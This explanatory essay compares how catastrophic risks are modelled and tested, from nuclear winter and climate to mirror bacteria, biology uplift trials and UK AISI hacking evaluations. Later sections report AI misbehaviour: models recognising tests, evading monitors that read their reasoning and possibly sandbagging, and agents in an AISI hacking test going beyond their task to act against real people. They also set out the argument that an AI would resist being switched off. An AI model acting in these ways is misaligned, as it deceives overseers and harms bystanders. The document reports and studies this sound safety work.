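Reisner et al. (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, challenged earlier estimates of how much smoke rises above the rain. The team at the Los Alamos laboratory used the same scenario of 100 small bombs but simulated the fireball and the spreading fire in detail before running a climate model. It found only limited, short-lived temperature changes, mainly around the Arctic. The simulated fires produced about 4 million tonnes of carbon, according to Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019). That is close to the older estimate, but only about a twentieth of the carbon rose high enough to escape the rain.

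Much of the disagreement between the two groups concerns the kind of fire the bombs would start, according to Dale Hess's comparison, *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020). In a firestorm, many fires merge, draw in air from all sides and produce one tall column of smoke. Other fires move along a front with the wind, and their smoke stays lower. The historical evidence comes from Hiroshima, which had a firestorm, and Nagasaki, which did not.

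Robock and colleagues objected that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel and too much wind, was too short (40 minutes), and left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud, which would push the smoke higher. They also thought the simulated district was more like a suburb than a city. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team answered the point about fuel with new simulations, some with enough fuel for a firestorm, and still found little extra soot at great heights. The team reported that the surface wind in its simulation was 2.4 metres a second, too weak to prevent a firestorm. It accepted that the effect of condensation needed more work, so that objection is probably the most important one still open.

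*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), by a group at Livermore, reached a result between the two. If the bombs burned dense city centres, the world would cool by 1 to 1.5 °C, according to ZME Science, while fires in suburbs would have almost no effect. The soot would dim sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier work. A war's effect on the climate would then depend heavily on which districts burned, and so more on targets and building materials than on the atmosphere.

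Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists' views also divide by employer. Those at universities and civilian agencies generally predict severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons generally doubt it. He argues that the laboratories have an interest in the answer, because the threat of a first strike is less credible if even a successful one would starve the country that launched it. Many scientists on the other side want fewer nuclear weapons, and Ross does not claim that they are neutral. Employment cannot fully explain the split, since the model from Livermore, a weapons laboratory, still produced substantial cooling.

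The US Congress requested an independent review, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee ran no models of its own and gave no death toll. It judged that scientists can simulate the climate's response fairly well but understand much less about how modern cities would burn and how societies would react. Uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. The committee's largest scenario used 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the table's largest war, partly because it expected states to hold about half their weapons in reserve. The committee recommended that several groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists do for global warming. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

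By a rough calculation, the missing research could change the estimated indirect death toll of a great-power war by a factor of ten or more. If only a fifth of the soot in the American–Russian scenario reached the upper atmosphere, that would still be 30 million tonnes, enough to leave well over a billion people without food, going by Xia and colleagues' figures. If a twentieth did, the amount would be 7.5 million tonnes, close to that in the smallest regional war. The dispute has little bearing on extinction, because even in the worst scenario more than a billion people would have enough to eat, and Australia and New Zealand would lose relatively little of their harvest. Extinction would require something further, such as a second catastrophe among the survivors, which none of these models includes.

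### How hot could it get?

Scientists have tested climate models far more than models of burning cities, and the central projections fall well short of a global catastrophe on the 10% threshold. The concern is the less likely outcomes. A standard approximation for the eventual warming from carbon dioxide is *S* × log₂(*C*/280), where *C* is the concentration in parts per million, 280 is the level before industry, and *S* is the warming from each doubling. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considers it very likely that *S* is between 2 and 5 °C. The planet might therefore eventually warm by 2 to 5 °C at 560 parts per million, and by 2.6 to 6.6 °C at 700. Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, says in the university's release *Climate change* (2022) that temperature rise has a "fat tail", meaning that extreme outcomes are improbable but more likely than a bell curve would imply.

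Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, argued that researchers had neglected this tail. When they searched the panel's reports for mentions of each level of warming, they found that warming of 3 °C or more received much less attention than its probability warranted. They argued that climate change contributed to the decline of some past societies and played a part in all five mass extinctions of the past half-billion years. It could also set off other disasters, such as war or epidemics, and weaken humanity's ability to recover from them. About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C. In one scenario of high emissions and population growth, that number rises to about 2 billion by 2070, in areas that include parts of two nuclear-armed states.

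*Considering catastrophe*, a release from the Potsdam climate institute (PIK), mentions other feedbacks besides thawing permafrost that could worsen the warming, including the loss of forests that absorb carbon and the loss of cloud cover. The concern about clouds comes from a 2019 simulation by Tapio Schneider and colleagues, in which low clouds over the subtropical oceans broke up at about 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide and the world warmed by a further 8 °C. That concentration is nearly three times today's, and the simulation covered only a small patch of atmosphere, so the result is more a reason for further research than a forecast.

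Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that scientists had, if anything, focused too much on extremes, because thousands of papers relied on a very-high-emissions scenario that had become implausible. Kemp and colleagues answered that even moderate emissions could produce high warming if the climate proved more sensitive than expected. Both points seem right. The scientists who design scenarios for the next generation of climate models have since dropped the previous highest pathway as implausible, so extreme warming now looks less likely but remains possible. The United Nations Environment Programme projected in 2025 that current policies would lead to 2.8 °C of warming by 2100, or 2.3 to 2.5 °C if governments kept their pledges.

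Estimating how many people warming would kill is much harder. In 2021 R. Daniel Bressler estimated that a path to about 4 °C of warming would cause 83 million additional deaths by 2100. This is about 1% of humanity spread over 80 years, but he counted only the direct effects of temperature on health, not hunger, floods or war. Kemp and colleagues base their argument for a worse outcome on those omitted effects, which nobody has modelled together. The idea that warming alone could cause extinction has even less support, since large areas would stay habitable at every temperature within the usual range of projections.

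### The ozone loss that did not happen

Models can also estimate the damage a risk would have done if people had not brought it under control. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a "world avoided", in which governments never restricted chlorofluorocarbons and production grew by 3% a year. In the simulation, the world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980.

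The simulated ozone loss included a sudden collapse over the tropics. Over Antarctica, chlorine destroys ozone fastest on the surfaces of icy clouds that form only in extreme cold. In the simulation, changes in air circulation gradually cooled the tropical lower stratosphere until the same chemistry started there too. Ozone at that height held steady until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero within five years, so a society monitoring only tropical ozone would have had very little warning. By 2060, summer levels of sunburn-causing ultraviolet radiation in the northern mid-latitudes had more than doubled.

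Later studies covered other kinds of harm. Paul Young and colleagues estimated in 2021 that ultraviolet damage to plants would have left 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon in vegetation and soils by the end of this century. The extra carbon dioxide would have warmed the planet by 0.5 to 1 °C. The ozone-destroying gases also trap heat, which would have brought the total warming to about 2.5 °C. According to an American estimate from the same year, the Montreal Protocol will have prevented 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among people born in the United States between 1890 and 2100.

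The physical part of these models is strong because chemists measured the key reactions in laboratories and observations of the Antarctic ozone hole confirmed them. The models are weaker in assuming that production of ozone-depleting chemicals would have kept growing for decades while the damage mounted, since people would surely have reacted at some point, even without a treaty in 1987. The simulations are best read as estimates of the harm from never acting. No study has derived a global death toll from them, let alone predicted extinction.

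### Stopping solar geoengineering

Suddenly stopping solar geoengineering would be dangerous because particles in the stratosphere fall out within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries. If the particles had been offsetting 2 °C of warming, most of that warming would occur within a decade or two. Damon Matthews and Ken Caldeira found in 2007 that temperatures could then rise up to 20 times faster than they were rising at the time of the study. Researchers call this rapid warming termination shock. Farms and forests would have only years to adjust to warming that would otherwise have taken generations.

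Andy Parker and Peter Irvine accepted the physics in 2018 but argued that the shock would be fairly easy to avoid. It would occur only if the spraying was hiding a lot of warming, stopped abruptly, and nobody restarted it. A programme that hid only a few tenths of a degree could stop without much harm, and a larger one could wind down over decades. After a breakdown, the particles already in the air would keep cooling the planet for some months, giving operators time to resume. Parker and Irvine concluded that spare equipment, and agreement among a few powerful countries, would protect the system against nearly any terrorist attack, natural disaster or change of government.

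Termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if solar geoengineering stopped suddenly, is probably a small risk by itself. The danger is greatest in the most extreme catastrophes, where it could make a disaster that people might have recovered from much worse. In 2013 Seth Baum and colleagues described a "double catastrophe", in which a war or pandemic wrecks the societies that run the geoengineering programme, and the survivors then face rapid warming as well. Spare aircraft would not prevent this if nobody could fly them. A nuclear winter would delay the warming, since soot would cool the planet for some years first.

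### Mirror bacteria

For mirror life, the predictions rest on biological reasoning rather than calculations. Living things recognise one another largely by molecular shape, and mirror molecules have the wrong shape. On this basis, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists called in *Science* in 2024 for a halt to research towards mirror bacteria, with a long technical report in support.

Immune systems detect many bacteria by their surface molecules, and build a lasting response by cutting up bacterial proteins and displaying the pieces. Mirror proteins resist this cutting. People born without some of these defences can die of ordinary infections, and mirror bacteria might leave everyone, along with many animals and plants, similarly vulnerable. In soil and water, viruses and microscopic predators limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria, but most viruses could not infect a mirror cell, and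 predators might fail to digest one. Much of the world's food would be the wrong shape for mirror bacteria, but some nutrients have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think these would support enough growth for the bacteria to spread.

Experiments with individual mirror molecules support parts of this argument. Nobody can safely test the whole argument, because no mirror bacterium exists, and Adamala and colleagues thought creating one was at least a decade away. The most uncertain step is how fast such an organism would grow outside a laboratory. A slow-growing one might die out or stay rare, but one that grew moderately well could spread through ecosystems for years with nothing to stop it. That would be one of the few ways a single accident might threaten human survival, because crops and wild species would suffer alongside people.

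Critics have so far focused more on what to restrict than on the immunology. Ting Zhu, a biologist in China who makes mirror-image molecules, argued in 2025 that a complete mirror organism is very far off, and that broad limits would hold back useful work on molecules that cannot reproduce. Adamala and colleagues also wanted research on such molecules to continue, so they and Zhu differ mainly on how early to set limits.

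More ordinary engineered pandemics can be modelled quantitatively. In the simplest model, if each infected person passes a disease to two others and nobody is immune or changes their behaviour, about 80% of the population eventually catches it. People do change their behaviour, which lowers the figure. The properties of a pathogen that does not exist have to be assumed, so any estimated death toll for an engineered pandemic largely reflects those assumptions.

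### Why AI has no comparable model

No equation links the abilities of an AI system to a number of deaths. If someone used AI to start a war or an epidemic, the models for wars and epidemics would apply. The argument that people could lose control of AI rests instead on a chain of claims about behaviour: that developers will build systems that plan better than people, that some of these systems will have aims their makers did not intend, that a system with almost any aim has reason to avoid being switched off, and that a capable enough system would succeed in avoiding it. Each claim is open to dispute, and experiments can test parts of some of them, but no physical law connects one to the next.

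The method of LA-602 doesn't help with loss of control. Assuming the most dangerous value for every doubtful step leads to extinction, while assuming the safest values leads to no harm. Sceptics reasonably object that an argument with so few measured quantities could justify almost any fear. But the lack of measurements also makes it impossible to show that the harm has an upper limit, as researchers can for nuclear war using the food models. Estimates of the harm therefore depend on how convincing people find the mechanism.

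| Risk | Modelled harm | Main uncertainty | Path to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition of the atmosphere | None, since energy losses exceed gains | Practically none today | Ruled out |
| Nuclear war | Up to 360 million direct deaths, and from hundreds of millions to 5 billion short of food | How much soot rises, and whether countries share food | None in the models; possible only through a further disaster |
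| Extreme climate change | 83 million deaths by 2100 from temperature alone at about 4 °C | Climate sensitivity, and effects on hunger and war | None modelled |
| Ozone loss without controls | 67% of ozone gone by 2065 | How long production would have kept growing | None modelled |
| Sudden end to solar geoengineering | Decades of hidden warming within a decade or two | Whether anyone could restart it | Only in combination with another catastrophe |
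| Mirror bacteria | No death toll; possible lethal infection of people, animals and plants | Growth outside the laboratory | Plausible if they grow well and spread widely |
| Engineered pandemic | Most people infected if nothing slows the spread | The pathogen's properties and people's response | Not established |
| Loss of control over AI | No physical model | Every step of the argument | Direct, if the argument holds |

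## What experiments and capability tests show

Researchers can test some of the steps that would lead to a pandemic or a loss of control over AI, although they cannot stage the catastrophe itself. For example, they can measure whether a chatbot helps an untrained person with laboratory work, or whether an AI agent can break into a well-defended computer network. How much they can learn about the catastrophe from such a test depends on how many other steps the catastrophe would require and how closely the test resembles real conditions.

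Nuclear weapons are an exception because states have tested them at full power. States have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, so there is no doubt that the bombs work. None of those tests burned a modern city, which is partly why physicists still disagree about the soot that burning cities would produce. For engineered pandemics and AI, it is uncertain whether an attacker or an AI system could carry out the dangerous act at all.

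### A laboratory trial with novices

One fear is that a chatbot could take the place of an expert adviser and let untrained people make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported the largest trial of this so far. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks in a working laboratory. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

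Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three tasks at the core of the sequence. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked.

Nine successes among 153 people are too few to support firm conclusions. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. From this, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have made novices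 a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than two and a half times as likely. The results fit a modest benefit well and are also consistent with no benefit. They do count against a very large benefit, at least for beginners using those models.

How much later models could help depends on why so many people failed. If laboratory work mainly requires hands-on practice, better advice will not help much. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any AI model, which supports this explanation. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) also supports it. It found that on biology tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

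The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. For one task, the original analysis had credited 56 members of the AI group with asking for the right materials. Many had asked for wrong materials as well, and only 29 then used a combination and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues blame several of the models' mistakes and report that 2026 models no longer make them.

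The 41% success rate among people with a workable plan probably overstates how often novices in general would succeed, since those who planned well may also have been better at lab work. But the reanalysis still weakens the claim that manual skill was the only barrier. The next step is to repeat the trial with a 2026 model, but nobody seems to have published such a trial, so the best experiment on this question tested models that are more than a year old.

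### Biology tests and declared thresholds

Developers act without waiting for such trials. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous capabilities at levels that include High and Critical. Under the 2025 version, a model was rated High in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in August 2025 as a precaution, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards that May for similar reasons. The novice trial included both models, but GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. A company may therefore declare that a model has reached a threshold because it cannot rule out a danger, even if no one has observed that danger.

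On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. The company rated both models High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Astra was the first model it released to the public at the High level for self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI. OpenAI wrote the thresholds and made these decisions itself, drawing partly on outside tests.

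One of the outside testers was SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a set of difficult virology questions, where the expert baseline is about 22%. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had scored only about three points lower. Scores on other tests rose or fell slightly, and SecureBio saw no clear jump in performance.

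Other testers reached different conclusions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI's own broad biology tests showed a small decline, while the firm Sequitur Research found large improvements and two experts judged the model weak at thinking up threats. Sequitur's test simulated laboratory work on harmless stand-in organisms, according to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported in the autumn that models were answering biology questions better but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). Models seem to be well ahead of most experts at answering hard questions but less reliable at finishing a long piece of work, which is roughly the gap seen in the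 novice trial.

Some developers of specialised AI tools for biology withhold details of how they built them, partly to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) presents a test, built with SecureBio, of whether a general AI agent can recreate such a tool from published information. When SecureBio ran the test, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 78% and 107%, in some cases beating the published tool. If this result holds up, withholding methods offers less protection than it used to.

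### Hacking tests

The evidence on hacking is stronger because a simulated network resembles a real one much more closely than an exam question resembles laboratory work. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI then worked with a security firm for five months to build a much harder network, Zero Energy. AISI did not deliberately add a way in, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

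AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took control of the network in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). If its true success rate on this network were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Its success rate on other networks could be quite different.

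AISI had expected the test to last longer. It concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. According to a summary by the Indian news site Mathrubhumi, that rating means a model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance.

Another outside firm, Irregular, tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any at the top level. GPT-6.2 Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used systems but also solved none of the 15 hardest challenges. It scored 53.5% on OpenAI's own test on flaws in web browsers, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, while thezvi reads Irregular's results as showing no gain. The failures at the top level seem slightly at odds with a threshold defined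 by hardened systems, although Irregular may set a stricter standard than OpenAI.

### The distance between a test and the world

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which Zero Energy was easier than a real attack. Automated security software ran on the network, but no human defenders were watching it. One of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the setup also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. The security centre warned against concluding that AI can reliably defeat any well-defended organisation.

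Other differences mean that the test may understate what a criminal could do with the model. A criminal could spend more money, give the model better tools or steer it when it got stuck. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). In general, success in a capability test proves that the model can do the task under those conditions, but failure may only mean that nobody found the right way to ask.

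The novice trial also left out steps, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into a single project. Real attackers would have to do all of this, so the trial overstates how far a lone beginner would get. It also could not detect any help AI might give with the missing steps. The trial covered only beginners. Hong and colleagues point out that trained people are better at spotting wrong answers and asking useful follow-up questions, so a group that includes scientists, as Aum Shinrikyo did, might gain more from the same model.

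Testers often switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do if they fail. The novices in the trial and AISI's hacking runs both used models without the usual safety filters. The public versions refuse many more requests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of attempts to trick models into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If about one in twelve attempts succeeds and each is independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once, though OpenAI also monitors suspicious accounts.

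Safeguards can get worse from one version to the next. SecureBio asked an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its outer filters off, for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The model refused only 2% of the time, whereas earlier models had always refused. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every request. Versions with full safeguards had blocked the requests even before this fix. Without an outside tester, the public might never have heard about the gap, and OpenAI might have found it later or not at all.

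A harder problem is that models may recognise a test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model that recognises a test might behave more cautiously than in ordinary use, and so look safer than it is. It might also do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. Thezvi suspects that sandbagging explains the flat biology scores. That is a guess, since scores vary between versions for many reasons, but the tests cannot easily rule it out. Studying the other risks involves no real equivalent of this problem, because viruses and warheads do not change their behaviour when someone measures them.

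### When the test is the hazard

Some experiments are dangerous in themselves. Fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died that year. An escaped virus could cause much more widespread harm because it can multiply.

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wanted to know whether H5N1 bird flu could start a human pandemic. The virus had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed from one person to another. Each team produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The ferrets infected this way survived, and nobody knows how either virus would have behaved in humans. The experiments showed that H5N1 could probably gain the ability to spread among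 mammals, but they also left two laboratories holding viruses with that ability.

In December 2011, a US biosecurity advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The next month, 39 influenza researchers agreed to a 60-day pause, but it lasted about a year. After seeing revised papers, the board reversed its position in March 2012, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared that spring and summer.

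Defenders of the experiments argued that health officials would now know which changes in the virus to look for in birds, and that vaccine makers could prepare. Critics replied that few countries tested birds often enough to use the information, and that a natural virus might become contagious through different changes. They also feared an accident. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would together have a chance of between 1% and nearly 10%. Fouchier objected that these figures came from laboratories with weaker precautions than his, and calculated that the risk was negligible. The long record of laboratory escapes makes that hard to accept, although few of the laboratories in it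 were as careful as he said his was.

Separately from the Hugging Face attack, AI testers have run into a milder form of the same problem. In a hacking test that it reported in August 2026, AISI gave agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. In a small number of runs, agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring runs in real time, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By 1 October it could resume most of its testing.

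Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. This made the test safer but somewhat less realistic. The influenza teams were less able to trade realism for safety. They could work behind stronger barriers, but they could answer their question only by producing a virus that spread.

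## What forecasters and expert assessments say

Experiments and capability tests measure single steps towards a catastrophe. To estimate its probability, someone has to judge how likely all the remaining steps are. A few people and institutions have published such judgements for several risks at once, so the risks can be compared directly.

### Toby Ord's estimates

The best-known figures come from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. He put asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers together at 1 in 10,000. His total, which includes unforeseen dangers, was 1 in 6, and AI accounts for more than half of it.

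Only Ord's estimate of natural risk draws on a long record, the 200,000 years that humans have survived. For AI, he started with about a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at almost every task within the century, which he took to be the general view among researchers. He then judged that people would lose control of their future in roughly one in five such cases, giving a total risk of about 1 in 10. For engineered pandemics, he discussed laboratory escapes and past weapons programmes, but he used no formula to get from that evidence to his estimate of 1 in 30.

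Ord warned that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. An error of that size could put engineered pandemics level with AI, but both would still be well above nuclear war and climate change. He also assumed that people would respond to the dangers as they grew, and said that his figures would otherwise have been higher. The figures are therefore an awkward measure of severity alone, because a low figure could mean that a danger is mild or that Ord expected people to deal with it.

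Ord's 2024 essay *The Precipice Revisited* describes the direction in which each risk had moved but gives no new numerical estimates. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen because emissions were heading for a lower path than the worst scenarios and scientists had narrowed the range of likely climate sensitivity. He thought nuclear risk had risen with the war in Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. He saw both progress and setbacks on pandemics and AI. Covid-19 had sped up vaccine technology, for example, but it had also exposed how badly many governments respond. AI systems trained on human writing might absorb human values more easily than the systems he had worried about in 2020, but companies were now racing to build them.

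### A tournament for forecasters

Ord's numbers are one person's opinion. The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute collected the opinions of 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote up the tournament's results on biological risks, 89 of them were superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions, and 80 were experts, some in a particular risk and some in existential risk generally.

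The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage, the organisers mixed the two groups. In the last, each team read another team's summary of the arguments, and its members could revise their forecasts again.

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the most accurate forecasters. For questions about years after 2030, the organisers therefore paid people for correctly predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for persuasive arguments. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), two of whom were organisers, had already written that spring in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments fit the subject poorly because feedback on accuracy is slow and good substitutes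 for distant outcomes are hard to find.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, with Ord's figures for comparison.

| Risk | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts in that risk | Existential catastrophe by 2120, Ord |
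|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9% | 1% | 6% | 17% |

Ord's figures cover every kind of existential catastrophe, not only extinction. The tournament has no row for climate change because its questions covered future temperatures and clean energy, but not the chance that warming would kill a tenth of humanity.

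The figures for pathogens are less reliable than the rest. The organisers' funders feared that discussing engineered diseases might spread dangerous ideas, so participants answered those questions in separate surveys, without debate. The 1% in the table is the median answer from only seven specialists in biological risk who completed the second survey.

Participants reasoned most confidently when they had historical data. For a natural disease that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, Williams reports that most teams started from a historical rate of about 0.3% a year, which implies a 20–24% chance by 2100. They then lowered that estimate, mainly because of vaccines, antibiotics and better public health. The final medians were 4% for superforecasters and 8% for experts. For engineered diseases, participants had almost no historical data and could not agree on whether to count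 failed attacks or suspected laboratory escapes.

Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. Experts gave a far higher probability than superforecasters that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity. But the two groups gave fairly similar answers when the tournament asked about particular routes, such as a laboratory escape or a state's use of a biological weapon. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have related their overall estimates to their estimates for each route, or that the experts had another route in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

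### How the threshold changes the ranking

Superforecasters estimated a 4% chance that nuclear war would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, nearly twice their 2.13% estimate for AI. But they considered AI about five times as likely to cause extinction, at 0.38% against 0.074%. These estimates imply that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 2% of nuclear ones. One possible reason is that a nuclear war could leave survivors in remote places, while an AI system with the goal of eliminating humanity might search for them.

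Neither ranking is the correct one, and combining the two into expected deaths does not settle which risk is larger, because the answer can depend on how many people die in catastrophes short of extinction, which the forecasters were not asked to estimate. If every such catastrophe killed exactly 10% of 8 billion people, the superforecasters' medians would imply about 44 million expected deaths from AI and 37 million from nuclear war. If such catastrophes killed 20% on average, nuclear war would rank first, with about 69 million expected deaths against 58 million for AI. The order changes at about 14%. These figures are only illustrative, because medians from separate questions do not strictly combine this way.

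AI specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%, while nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 8%. The AI estimate is also higher for extinction. But these estimates come from different people judging different risks, and some specialists may have chosen their field because they were already very worried about its dangers.

Rose Hadshar, who analysed the AI forecasts with the institute, writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between risks but not on how large the risks are. This is roughly true of the ratio between nuclear war and natural dangers, but not of the ratio between AI and nuclear war, which Ord puts at 100 to 1 and the superforecasters at about 5 to 1.

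Superforecasters also expected nuclear and AI risk to change differently over time. They gave a nuclear catastrophe a 0.5% chance by 2030, 1.83% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. That is a fairly steady 0.04% to 0.07% a year, as one would expect of a state risk. They gave an AI catastrophe a 0.01% chance by 2030 and 0.73% by 2050, which makes the yearly risk in the 2030s and 2040s about 30 times the yearly risk before 2030. Their view of AI therefore depended heavily on when powerful systems would arrive.

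The nuclear forecasts are hard to reconcile with Hellman's estimate, based on history, that the chance of a full-scale nuclear war is 1% a year. That rate implies a 54% chance of such a war between 2022 and 2100. If the superforecasters' 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe is also right, only about 7% of those wars would kill a tenth of humanity. Few people on the pessimistic side of the dispute over soot would accept a share that low. So the superforecasters must think either that a full-scale war is much less likely than Hellman does, or that most such wars would cause far less famine than the more pessimistic models predict.

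Surveys that define severity more loosely rank the risks differently again. For its 2025 *Global Risks Report*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 900 experts to rate the severity of 33 risks over the next ten years. Extreme weather came first, followed by biodiversity loss and critical changes to the Earth's natural systems, and harmful outcomes of AI came sixth. The Forum includes risks that could damage a significant share of the world's economy, population or natural resources. Floods and droughts can do that without killing close to a tenth of humanity, so this ranking does not contradict the tournament's.

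### Why neither side moved

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's views much, though the organisers had hoped that four months of argument would bring them closer together. They also report that the groups disagreed most about AI.

The superforecasters may have given lower estimates because they doubted that advanced AI would arrive this century. A survey after the tournament partly tested this by asking people to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Hadshar reports that, among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% under this assumption, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still about six times the superforecasters', down from nine times, so most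 of the disagreement seems to be about what would happen once such systems existed.

Superforecasters doubted that an AI system could reach people living in remote places, or would have any reason to make the effort to kill them. They also expected people to fight back. The more worried participants answered that a system might act first to avoid being switched off, or use up resources that people need to live, and that it might need to succeed only once.

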